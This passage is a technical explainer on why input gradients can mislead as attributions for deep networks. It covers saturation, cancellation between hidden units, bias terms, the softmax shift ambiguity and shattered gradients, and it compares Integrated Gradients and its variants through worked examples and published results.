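# Why gradients lose information on the way to the input, and how hidden layers are used to correct attribution

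## How a prediction is traced back to the input

An attribution method explains a single decision of a machine-learning model. It takes one input, such as a photograph, and one output, such as the model's confidence that the photograph contains a fireboat, and gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to that output. People use these numbers to debug a model and to decide whether to trust it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied one such method to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the word "charles" pushed the model towards predicting a yes-or-no answer.

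The usual way to get such numbers from a neural network is to calculate backwards from the output to the input, one layer at a time.

### Layers, activations and scores

A deep network is a chain of functions, which Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write as

$$f(x) = f_L \circ \cdots \circ f_1(x).$$

Layer $f_1$ takes the input $x$, layer $f_2$ takes the result, and so on up to $f_L$, which produces the output. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, most commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units. A unit's activation is its value for a particular input.

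The input features are the numbers that enter the first layer. In an image, they are the three colour values of each pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. For text, the model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The backward calculation ends at these embeddings, so an analyst has to combine the values for a token's entries, for instance by adding them up, to get one number per token.

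Some papers call input features "input parameters", which can be confusing because "parameters" in machine learning normally means the weights a network learns in training. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) keeps the terms apart. It also distinguishes feature attribution, which scores pixels or tokens, from component attribution, which scores neurons or layers. Attribution through hidden layers doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it scores internal units partly in order to score pixels.

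A classifier produces one output score per class. This score may be the logit, which is the raw number from the last layer, or the probability that the softmax function computes from all the logits. Papers differ on which they explain. Sundararajan and colleagues used the probability, while the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the task formally. For an input with $N$ features and one output score $S_c$, usually the score for the correct class, an attribution is a list $R_1, \dots, R_N$ of each feature's contribution to $S_c$. Positive entries count for the class and negative ones against it. If the input is an image, the list can be arranged in the image's shape to form a heat map.

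### The backward pass

The gradient of an output score is the list of its derivatives, one for each feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when its feature alone changes very slightly.

Write $h_0 = x$ for the input, $h_l$ for the activations of layer $l$, and $g_l$ for the gradient of the score with respect to $h_l$. The Jacobian $J_l$ is the matrix of derivatives for layer $l$: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which unit $i$ of that layer changes with unit $j$ of the layer below. The chain rule then gives

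$$g_{l-1} = J_l^{\top} g_l, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad g_0 = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_l^{\top}\, g_l .$$

The gradient at the input is the gradient at a hidden layer multiplied by the transposed Jacobian (rows and columns swapped) of every layer from that layer down to the first.

For a layer with ReLUs, this multiplication sets to zero the gradient of every unit whose weighted sum was negative, because a small change in that sum leaves the activation at zero. It then passes the remaining gradients down through the weights, so each lower unit receives a weighted sum of the gradients of all the units it feeds.

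Software never has to write these matrices out. Each layer only needs a routine that multiplies a vector by its Jacobian, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains. One backward sweep gives the derivative for every input feature, exact apart from rounding. Working forwards from the inputs would take a separate pass for each feature, according to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), so the picture above would need 150,528 passes.

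Ancona and colleagues write the same gradient as a sum over every path that connects the feature to the output. Each path adds the product of the weights and the nonlinearities' derivatives along it. These products can have opposite signs, in which case they cancel.

### An example small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two input features, two hidden units and one output score:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2 .$$

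For the input $x = (2, 1)$, the weighted sums are 3 and 1. Both are positive, so the activations are $h = (3, 1)$ and the score is $y = 3 - 2 = 1$.

Now go backwards. The score is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so the gradient at the hidden layer is just the pair of weights, $(1, -2)$. Both ReLUs are on, so the Jacobian of the first layer is its weight matrix, and

$$g_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

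The derivative for $x_1$ is zero because raising $x_1$ a little raises both $h_1$, which pushes the score up at a rate of 2, and $h_2$, which pushes it down at a rate of 2. Near this input the score equals $4 - 3x_2$, which does not contain $x_1$. But the score still depends on $x_1$ in the ordinary sense, since setting $x_1$ to 0 while leaving $x_2$ at 1 switches off both hidden units and lowers the score from 1 to 0.

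### Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients

With a linear model, people judge the importance of a feature by multiplying its coefficient by its value. The products add up to the prediction, less the constant term. The inventors of Integrated Gradients start from this habit in The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, their plain-language account of the method. For a deep network, the gradient is the nearest thing to a set of coefficients, and the same recipe gives gradient × input:

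$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the small example this yields $0$ for $x_1$ and $-3$ for $x_2$, a total of $-3$, although the score is 1. The total can also fall far short of the score in a real network. For one image, a network gave the class "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961, but the gradient × input values added up to about 0.000046 because the score had gone flat around that image, an effect known as saturation.

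Gradient × activation is the same product computed at a hidden layer, with activations in place of input values. In the example, it is $3 \times 1 = 3$ for $h_1$ and $1 \times (-2) = -2$ for $h_2$.

Integrated Gradients, or IG, replaces the single gradient with an average. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "no information", such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradients it meets on the way, and multiplies by the distance that each feature has travelled:

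$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ is the output score as a function of the input.

We can apply this to the example with the baseline $(0, 0)$, where the score is 0. The points on the line are $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The weighted sum for $h_1$ is $3\alpha$, which is positive for every $\alpha > 0$, and the one for $h_2$ is $3\alpha - 2$, which is positive only after $\alpha = 2/3$. So the gradient is $(2, -1)$ for the first two thirds of the line and $(0, -3)$ for the last third. The average is $(4/3, -5/3)$, and multiplying by the input $(2, 1)$ gives $8/3$ for $x_1$ and $-5/3$ for $x_2$. $x_1$ now has the largest share, although its gradient at the input is zero.

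These two numbers add up to 1, the change in score between baseline and input. This property is called completeness, and Sarpong and Commey give a short proof. Let $s(\alpha)$ be the score at position $\alpha$ on the line. By the chain rule, $s'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the derivative for that feature. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the IG values on the right. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the change in score, though a translation model took 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off.

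Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG assigns one half to each feature. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it assigns 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Neither result is wrong, since each compares the input with a different baseline, but a heat map is hard to interpret when its baseline isn't given.

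Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. For images they use black. For text they use an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no word but works reasonably well because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so its attribution is always zero, even if it belongs to the object being classified, such as a black sheep.

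### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heat map that highlights the boat looks right, but it may not be right about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

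An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something.

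Researchers therefore test attributions by intervening on the input. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the two tests that image researchers now use most:

- **Deletion.** Replace pixels with a constant colour, starting with those that the attribution ranks highest, and plot the probability of the class as they disappear. A steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts in the attribution's favour.
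- **Insertion.** Start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the pixels in the same order. Here a steep rise and a large area are good. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur over a blank canvas because an oval patch on a blank canvas can make a classifier report a balloon.

The equivalent tests for text remove the highest-ranked tokens, or keep only those, and measure the change in the prediction. A known weakness of both kinds of test is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data.

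Localisation tests compare the attribution with a region that a person marked. In the pointing game, an attribution scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel lies inside the box around the object. Another test treats the highest-ranked pixels as a mask and divides the area where the mask and the marked region overlap by the total area the two cover. These tests tend to reward attributions that look plausible to a person. As Petsiuk and colleagues point out, a model may recognise cars partly by the road beneath them, and an attribution that correctly highlights the road then scores lower.

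### In what sense can an exact gradient lose information?

The backward pass computes the gradient exactly, but the gradient at the input can leave out information present at the hidden layers. In the small example, the hidden layer has clear evidence for the class ($h_1$) and against it ($h_2$), but the two cancel to zero at $x_1$. Someone who knew the weights could recover the hidden gradient in this case. This is impossible in general, because many different hidden gradients produce the same input gradient when a layer has more units than the layer below it or when some of its ReLUs are off. In very deep networks, the gradient can also vary almost like random noise between nearby inputs, a problem called shattered gradients.

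This makes stopping at the hidden layer look attractive. The gradient × activation values there, $3$ and $-2$, keep the opposing evidence separate and add up to the score of 1 without any baseline or averaging. *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs* (2022) argues more generally that IG at the input may miss features that the hidden layers capture, and proposes a variant that integrates the gradients at a hidden layer. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) treats the activations $A$ of any layer as an input and the rest of the network as a function $f'$, so that $y = f'(A)$ and the same attribution formulas apply.

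However, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are not input features. Each depends on both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the values $3$ and $-2$ do not show how much either feature contributed. A further step has to map them back to the input through the layers that the method skipped. The evidence that one layer is better than another is also weaker than it looks. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* found hardly any difference between layers in attribution error, its own numerical measure, whereas the usual tests rank some layers above others. Either those tests detect something about the layers that a numerical check cannot, or part of the ranking comes from the tests themselves and from how each method turns hidden scores into pixels.

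## What the gradient leaves out by the time it reaches the input

In the two-feature example, the gradient for $x_1$ was zero at an input where $x_1$ mattered, because the effects of two hidden units cancelled. Gradients can be equally misleading for other reasons, and moving to a hidden layer helps with only some of them.

### Saturation and switched-off units

The smallest case has one input and one ReLU:

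$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, the ReLU receives $1 - 2 = -1$ and returns zero, and a small change in $x$ doesn't alter that. The gradient is therefore 0, and gradient × input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. Yet moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only feature that could have caused the change.

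The gradient can be misleadingly small even when a unit hasn't switched off completely. The smooth curve $1 - e^{-5x}$ rises from 0 to 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. Any method that uses only the slope at the input can therefore understate the input's effect.

Trained image classifiers do saturate. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan brightened thirty images step by step from black to their normal brightness and ran them through GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier. The probability of the top class levelled off for all thirty images, usually at about a fifth of normal brightness. The raw class scores levelled off too, so the softmax, which flattens any probability close to 1, doesn't fully explain the effect.

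The gradient at full brightness was a poor guide to which pixels mattered. GoogLeNet classified one photograph as "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly to 0.997. They suspect that training causes good classifiers to saturate, because the gradients for a useful feature are large early on and shrink once the network has learned the feature and the image lies far from the decision boundary.

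Stopping at a hidden layer does not always solve the problem. In the one-ReLU function, the gradient vanishes just below the hidden unit, whose own gradient is $-1$, but in a deep network units higher up can saturate as well. The activations in GoogLeNet's intermediate layers also stopped changing as the images brightened.

Every attention layer in a language model uses a softmax, which can saturate. The softmax turns match scores between tokens into weights, which set how much each token contributes to the current position. If only one match score varies, its weight follows a sigmoid curve, which is flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 5 on one prompt, giving a weight of 0.993, and 0 on another, giving a weight of 0.5. The true change in the weight is $-0.493$. The gradient estimate is the slope at the first score, 0.0066, times the change in score, $-5$. This gives $-0.033$, about a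 fifteenth of the true change.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *AtP*, where they estimated how much a language model's output would change if a component's activation took the value it has on another prompt. Running the model again for every component is exact but slow, so researchers often use attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the change in activation. On Pythia-12B, this method badly underestimated the effect of many of the vectors that feed into the attention scores. Kramár and colleagues corrected most of these errors by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only from that point on.

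*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines where the shortcut's errors generally come from. It compares the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the output as a function of that neuron, which includes the effects of the rest of the network. In three families of language models, the output's curvature was 2 to 66 times the activation function's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Most of the error therefore arises above the component. This limits any hidden-layer method that uses a single gradient, because stopping early avoids errors from the layers below but not from the nonlinearities above.

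### Why averaging along a path only partly helps

Integrated Gradients attributes the one-ReLU function correctly by averaging the gradient along the line from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is $1/2$. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in output. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) uses the same function but gives the result as 2, which would require an average gradient of 1.

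With more than one feature, IG has a weakness, because completeness fixes only the total. Where the output is flat along the path, the contributions of all the features must add up to zero, but each of them can still be large. A second feature is enough to show this:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 3x_1 - 3x_2 .$$

With the input $(2, 2)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, the two features rise together, so the extra terms cancel along the whole path. The output again climbs from 0 to 1 in the first half and stays at 1 in the second. The gradient is $(4, -3)$ in the first half and $(3, -3)$ in the second, so IG gives 7 to $x_1$ and $-6$ to $x_2$. The second half contributes 3 of the 7 and $-3$ of the $-6$, even though the output is constant there.

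Whether those contributions belong in the explanation is debatable. The gradients are exact, and $F$ would change if $x_1$ or $x_2$ changed alone. But the contributions don't help explain the rise from 0 to 1, which is what IG is meant to divide among the features.

In real networks, gradients from the saturated part of the path can outweigh those from the rest. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) splits the path at the point where the class score has covered 90 per cent of its total change. For the image classifier Inception-v3, this happened after only 28 per cent of the path, on average over 2,500 ImageNet images. The remaining 72 per cent accounted for a tenth of the change in score, yet its attributions were about 2.5 times as large, by norm, as those from the first part. The ratio was about 1.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.7 for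 VGG-19. The complete IG map for Inception-v3 was also more similar to the map from the saturated part (cosine similarity 0.88) than to the map from the first part (0.63). *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows the same pattern for one image, where the output hardly changed over the last 70 per cent of the path while the gradients stayed large.

The saturated part was also less faithful. Miglani and colleagues deleted pixels from highest-ranked to lowest and in the reverse order, then measured the area between the two curves, which is larger for a better ranking. On Inception-v3 the area was 0.284 for the early part of the path, 0.157 for the saturated part and 0.249 for ordinary IG. Left IG, which cuts the path off at the 90 per cent mark, therefore gave a better ranking than using the whole path.

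Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) replaces the cut-off with a weight. It multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point of the path:

$$\text{IDG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, s'(\alpha)\, d\alpha ,$$

where $s(\alpha)$ is the score at position $\alpha$ on the line and $\partial F / \partial x_i$ is the gradient at the same position. Flat stretches drop out, and steep ones count for more. A steep stretch can be very short, so Walker and colleagues also concentrate their sampling there. In one example they placed 31 of 50 steps in the first fifth of the path, where the class score rose from 0 to 7.2.

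On 5,000 ImageNet images, IDG had the best result in all twelve combinations of three classifiers and four insertion or deletion measures. On ResNet101, its insertion score was 0.592, against 0.498 for IG and 0.535 for Left IG. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.108, against 0.181 for IG and 0.148 for Left IG. Both the weights and the denser sampling contribute to this gain. In a separate comparison on ResNet101, the deletion score was 0.167 for IG, 0.146 with only the denser sampling added, 0.135 with only the weights added, and 0.110 with both.

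IDG pays for this with completeness. Walker and colleagues argue that it keeps the formal properties of IG as long as the output never falls along the path. The one-ReLU function never falls, but IDG gives $x$ a score of 2 for a change of 1. In general, the IDG scores add up to the integral of $s'(\alpha)^2$, so doubling a model's output would quadruple them. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, give the formula for any weight $g(\alpha)$: the total misses the change in output by

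$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - g(\alpha)\big)\, s'(\alpha)\, d\alpha ,$$

which is zero for ordinary IG, where $g = 1$, and usually isn't otherwise. Their own weight rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. That reduces random noise in the result, but it also puts the most weight on the end of the path where classifiers tend to saturate.

A method from the same year as IDG avoids the problem with the total. *IDGI* (2023) takes the change in output over each small step and shares it out in proportion to the squared gradients. Flat steps have nothing to share, and the scores always add up to the total change. But the squares remove the signs. These are the results for $F$ at $(2, 2)$:

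| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total (true change: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| IG | 7 | −6 | 1 |
| Left IG, cut at 90 per cent | 3.6 | −2.7 | 0.9 |
| IG with a weight rising evenly from 0 to 1 | 3.25 | −3 | 0.25 |
| IDG | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| IDGI | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 |

IDGI gives $x_2$ a positive score, even though raising $x_2$ lowers the output everywhere. Insertion and deletion tests cannot detect when the scores add up to the wrong total, because they use only the order of the scores.

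The advantage of reweighting also varies by model and test. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared several path methods, though not IDG, on six ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet101, IDGI beat plain IG on insertion by 0.492 to 0.395. Plain IG had the best result on a related test, which restores pixels to a blurred image and records how soon the classifier is right again. The paper's own reweighting method beat the strongest alternative by an average of only 0.44 per cent on tests of this kind.

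Weighting the gradients along a path can't give an input any credit if its gradient is zero on the whole path. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(2, 1)$, $x_2$ is smaller than $x_1$ everywhere on the straight line from $(0, 0)$ after its starting point, so its gradient is zero there and it gets no attribution. Yet $x_2$ is a backup, because if $x_1$ were set to zero, the output would fall to 1 instead of 0. (Attention in language models has a similar backup, known as self-repair.) *IG2* (2024) uses this function to argue for a different baseline and a curved path.

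### Cancellation between hidden units

In the next example the gradient is also zero everywhere, but for a different reason. Let

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad f = 5h_1 - 5h_2 .$$

The gradients at $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 5 and $-5$. Both units have derivative 1 with respect to $x$, so the input gradient is $5 - 5 = 0$. At $x = 3$, gradient × activation gives 15 for $h_1$ and $-15$ for $h_2$, while gradient × input gives 0. IG also gives 0 for any baseline.

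The input gradient correctly gives the total effect of $x$ as zero, since the output is 0 for every value of $x$. But it doesn't show that the network computes two large contributions and subtracts one from the other, so a network that ignored $x$ altogether would have the same gradient.

People disagree about whether an attribution should show the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan hold that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, and they count it as an advantage of IG that it meets this condition by definition. By that standard, an attribution to the input should not depend on the values 15 and $-15$, which are details of how the network is built. Someone who wants to know which pixels to change has no use for these values, but they matter to someone debugging the network or planning to edit it, because removing $h_2$ would change the output from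 0 to 15.

The backward step from the hidden layer to $x$ keeps only the sum of the two hidden gradients. The pairs $(5, -5)$, $(2, -2)$ and $(0, 0)$ all give an input gradient of 0, and $(3, 0)$ and $(10, -7)$ both give 3. More generally, adding any vector that the transposed Jacobian maps to zero to the hidden gradient leaves the input gradient unchanged. If a layer has $m$ units and its Jacobian has rank $r$, these vectors form a space of $m - r$ dimensions. For a layer of 1,000 units computed from 300 inputs, that is at least 700 dimensions, and more if inactive ReLUs lower the rank below 300.

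Near-cancellation can distort an estimate of the total effect, although exact cancellation does not. Suppose a component of a language model raises the output by 10 through its direct connection and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so that its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimate becomes $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, and the component looks a tenth as important as it is. Kramár and colleagues found real cases of this. To reduce the problem, they repeated the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and averaged the absolute values of the results. In one test, this recovered three components that the ordinary gradient had greatly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a typical ratio of 0.77 among components with a direct effect.

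### Constant terms

The functions $3x$ and $3x + 4$ have the same gradient. At $x = 2$, gradient × input is 6 for both, but the outputs are 6 and 10.

Networks contain many such constants, because most units add a learned number, the bias, to their weighted sum. Around almost any input a ReLU network is exactly linear, and there its output splits into two sums:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k} ,$$

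where $b_k$ runs over all the biases in the network. Gradient × input contains only the first sum. In the two-feature example of the previous section, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ has a bias of $-2$, and the score changes with that bias at a rate of $-2$. The second sum is therefore 4, which explains how a gradient × input total of $-3$ could go with a score of 1. For the one-ReLU function at $x = 2$, the entire output of 1 sits in the second sum.

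Computing attribution at a hidden layer recovers part of the bias contribution that is missing at the input. The bias of $-2$ is already included in the activation $h_2 = 1$, which is why the gradient × activation values 3 and $-2$ added up to the score. This leaves out only the biases of the layers above. FullGrad, which combines several layers, adds all the bias terms back as separate scores.

IG treats constants differently because it explains a change from a baseline. For $3x + 4$ at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0, it gives 6, and the 4 cancels because it is in the output at both the baseline and the input. This seems right for a constant added at the very end. A bias inside a ReLU unit also sets the point at which the unit switches on, and this affects IG because it determines where along the path the gradient changes.

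### The softmax allows every class score to shift

So far the class score has been a given. In a classifier that ends in a softmax, however, the predictions don't fully determine the scores. The softmax turns the scores $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}} .$$

Adding the same amount $g(x)$ to every score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, so the factor cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that $g$ can therefore be any function of the input, and that it changes the gradient of every score without changing any prediction.

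If two classes have scores $f_1 = 2x$ and $f_2 = x$, the probability of class 1 is $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ and the gradient of its score is 2. Adding $g = -5x$ to both scores changes them to $-3x$ and $-4x$. The probability stays the same, but the gradient changes from 2 to $-3$, so a feature that seemed to count for the class now seems to count against it. Adding $g = -f_1$ instead would make the score of class 1 zero for every input, and its heat map would be blank. IG has the same problem when it explains a raw class score, since its attributions shift by the IG of $g$.

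Gradients of class scores often look sensible, even though the scores are this loosely tied to predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that the scores can be read as an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that ordinary training happens to bring this model fairly close to the real images. When they trained classifiers to bring the implicit model closer to the data, the gradients became more structured and explanatory, and when they pushed it further away, the gradients became less so. On this account, a neat gradient map partly shows what a typical member of the class looks like, which is different from what made the classifier choose that class over the others.

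The same problem arises at any hidden layer whose activations are enough to compute $g$. A layer's gradient is unaffected by $g$ only if $g$ reaches the scores by a route that bypasses that layer. In the last hidden layer, each class has a weight vector $w_i$, and its score is $w_i \cdot h$ plus a bias. Adding the same vector $v$ to every $w_i$ raises all the scores by $v \cdot h$ without changing the probabilities, but it changes the hidden gradient for class $i$ from $w_i$ to $w_i + v$. The training loss doesn't determine $v$, because it depends only on the probabilities. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes the shared part towards zero, so in practice the ambiguity may be smaller than the algebra allows.

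Comparing two classes removes the added function, which cancels in the difference $f_c - f_k$ at the input and at every hidden layer. In the example, the difference is $x$ both before and after the shift, with a gradient of 1. The predictions also determine the difference, because it equals $\log(p_c / p_k)$. Researchers who study language models often explain such a difference, for example the score of the correct next word minus that of a wrong one. The result then depends on which alternative is chosen, and evidence that supports both classes equally cancels out, so a comparison of "cat" with "dog" would give little credit to fur.

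Another option is to explain the log-probability of the class. Its gradient is an average over all the comparisons, weighted by probability:

$$\nabla \log p_c = \sum_k p_k \,\big(\nabla f_c - \nabla f_k\big) .$$

The gradient of the log-probability is also unaffected by $g$, but it brings saturation back. The term for $k = c$ is zero, and the other weights are tiny when the classifier is confident. For the fireboat image, where the probability is 0.999961, they add up to 0.000039. The raw score of one class avoids the saturation that the softmax adds, but its gradient is open to arbitrary shifts. The difference between two scores avoids both problems but requires choosing a rival class.

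The ambiguity also affects tests that delete pixels to evaluate a heat map. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy in these tests, since a change in the raw score may reflect only the implicit model of the images.

### Information that the network discards on the way forward

All these gaps concern the gradient, which is computed from the output back to the input. Separately, a network discards information about the input during the forward pass. Two images that differ only in the background may produce nearly the same activations in a late layer, which leaves later layers little information to distinguish them.

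Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, measure the information a layer discards in two ways. To compute strict information discarding, they add random noise to every pixel, making it as strong as they can while keeping the layer's activations within a small fixed distance of their original values. Pixel $i$'s score is $\log \sigma_i$ plus a constant, where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the noise it tolerates. A high score means the layer barely depends on the pixel's exact value. To compute reconstruction uncertainty, they train another network to rebuild the image from the layer's activations and measure how uncertain the result is.

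A pixel's effect on the network doesn't determine how well it can be reconstructed. The reconstruction may fill in a pixel from its neighbours even if the network doesn't use it. Conversely, if a unit computes the sum of all pixels, every pixel affects the unit, but no individual pixel can be recovered from the sum.

Deeper classifiers usually discarded more than shallow ones. Ma and colleagues don't consider this a fault, because a classifier should drop what is irrelevant to the class, and features that ignore more of the input may be more robust to noise.

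They also took a network trained to recognise birds, divided the weights and biases of one layer by 4, and multiplied the weights of the next layer by 4, which leaves the output unchanged. Their measures stayed the same, but the size of the gradient maps changed. The raw size of the gradient therefore can't show that one layer matters more than another. This rescaling doesn't affect gradient × activation at the rescaled layer, because the gradient grows by a factor of 4 and the activation shrinks by the same factor.

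Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied the noise test to word embeddings in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*. Information about individual words fell from layer to layer in BERT (a pre-trained language model), a smaller Transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads word by word), but not in a convolutional network, where several of the layers work side by side. On a sentence from a film review, BERT first dropped words such as "to" and "it" and kept "charm" and "memorable" to the end. Guan and colleagues distinguish this measure of how much of a word a layer still encodes from attribution, which measures how much the word contributes to the output.

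The small functions show how poorly the input gradient can reflect the information the hidden layer keeps about the input. In the cancelling network, the hidden layer holds two exact copies of $x$, but the input gradient is zero. In the network that sums its pixels, every pixel has a gradient of 1, but the hidden unit holds only the sum, not the individual pixel values. The one-ReLU function loses both the gradient and the information that distinguishes $x = 2$ from $x = 3$, since the hidden unit and the gradient are zero at both points. Hidden-layer attribution can recover the opposing contributions in the cancelling network, but it cannot distinguish two inputs that the layer maps to the same activations.

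## How noise enters the gradient as it passes through many layers

Saturation and cancellation make the input gradient omit things the network uses, but the gradient can also gain structure that has little to do with the decision. Plotted as a heat map, the raw gradient of an image classifier usually looks like speckle scattered over the whole picture, including the background. Several mechanisms could produce this speckle.

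### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) avoided the complications of real data by studying the gradient in networks that take one number and return one number. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLU units with random, untrained weights. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

If the units were linear, the derivative would be the same everywhere. With one hidden layer of ReLUs, units switch on one after another as the input grows, and each adds its own random weight to the derivative. The derivative therefore follows a random walk, with similar values at neighbouring inputs. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so its value at one input did not help predict its value at the next. The derivative of a 50-layer network with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, was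 somewhere between a random walk and white noise.

The explanation uses the sum over paths from the first section. A path contributes to the gradient only if every ReLU along it is on. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs depends on how many active paths the inputs share. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half the units in a layer and that a quarter are on for both. Half of one input's active units are then also active for the other, and over $L$ layers the shared fraction of paths is

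$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

This describes typical pairs of inputs, but two inputs close enough to switch on exactly the same units have the same gradient at any depth.

$L$ counts the layers between a unit and the output, so the formula applies to hidden layers too. The correlation is 1/8 three layers below the output and less than one in a million twenty layers below, which is a reason to take the gradient at a late hidden layer.

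Skip connections slow the decay in correlation. At each layer, one part of the gradient passes straight through and is the same for both inputs, while the other part goes through the weights and is only half shared. The variance therefore doubles per layer and the covariance grows by a factor of $3/2$, so the correlation after $L$ layers is $(3/4)^L$. If the network uses batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's values to a standard range) and multiplies each layer's contribution by a small factor $\beta$, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$. For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$.

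This analysis covers networks at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training, but they didn't derive by how much. They saw the same loss of structure with depth in convolutional networks given real photographs, so it isn't limited to networks with a single input unit. The theory also doesn't directly explain speckle in a heat map, because it compares the gradient at different inputs, whereas speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one input.

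### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

If part of the gradient varies randomly between nearby inputs, averaging over such inputs should cancel it. SmoothGrad does this by adding random Gaussian noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients:

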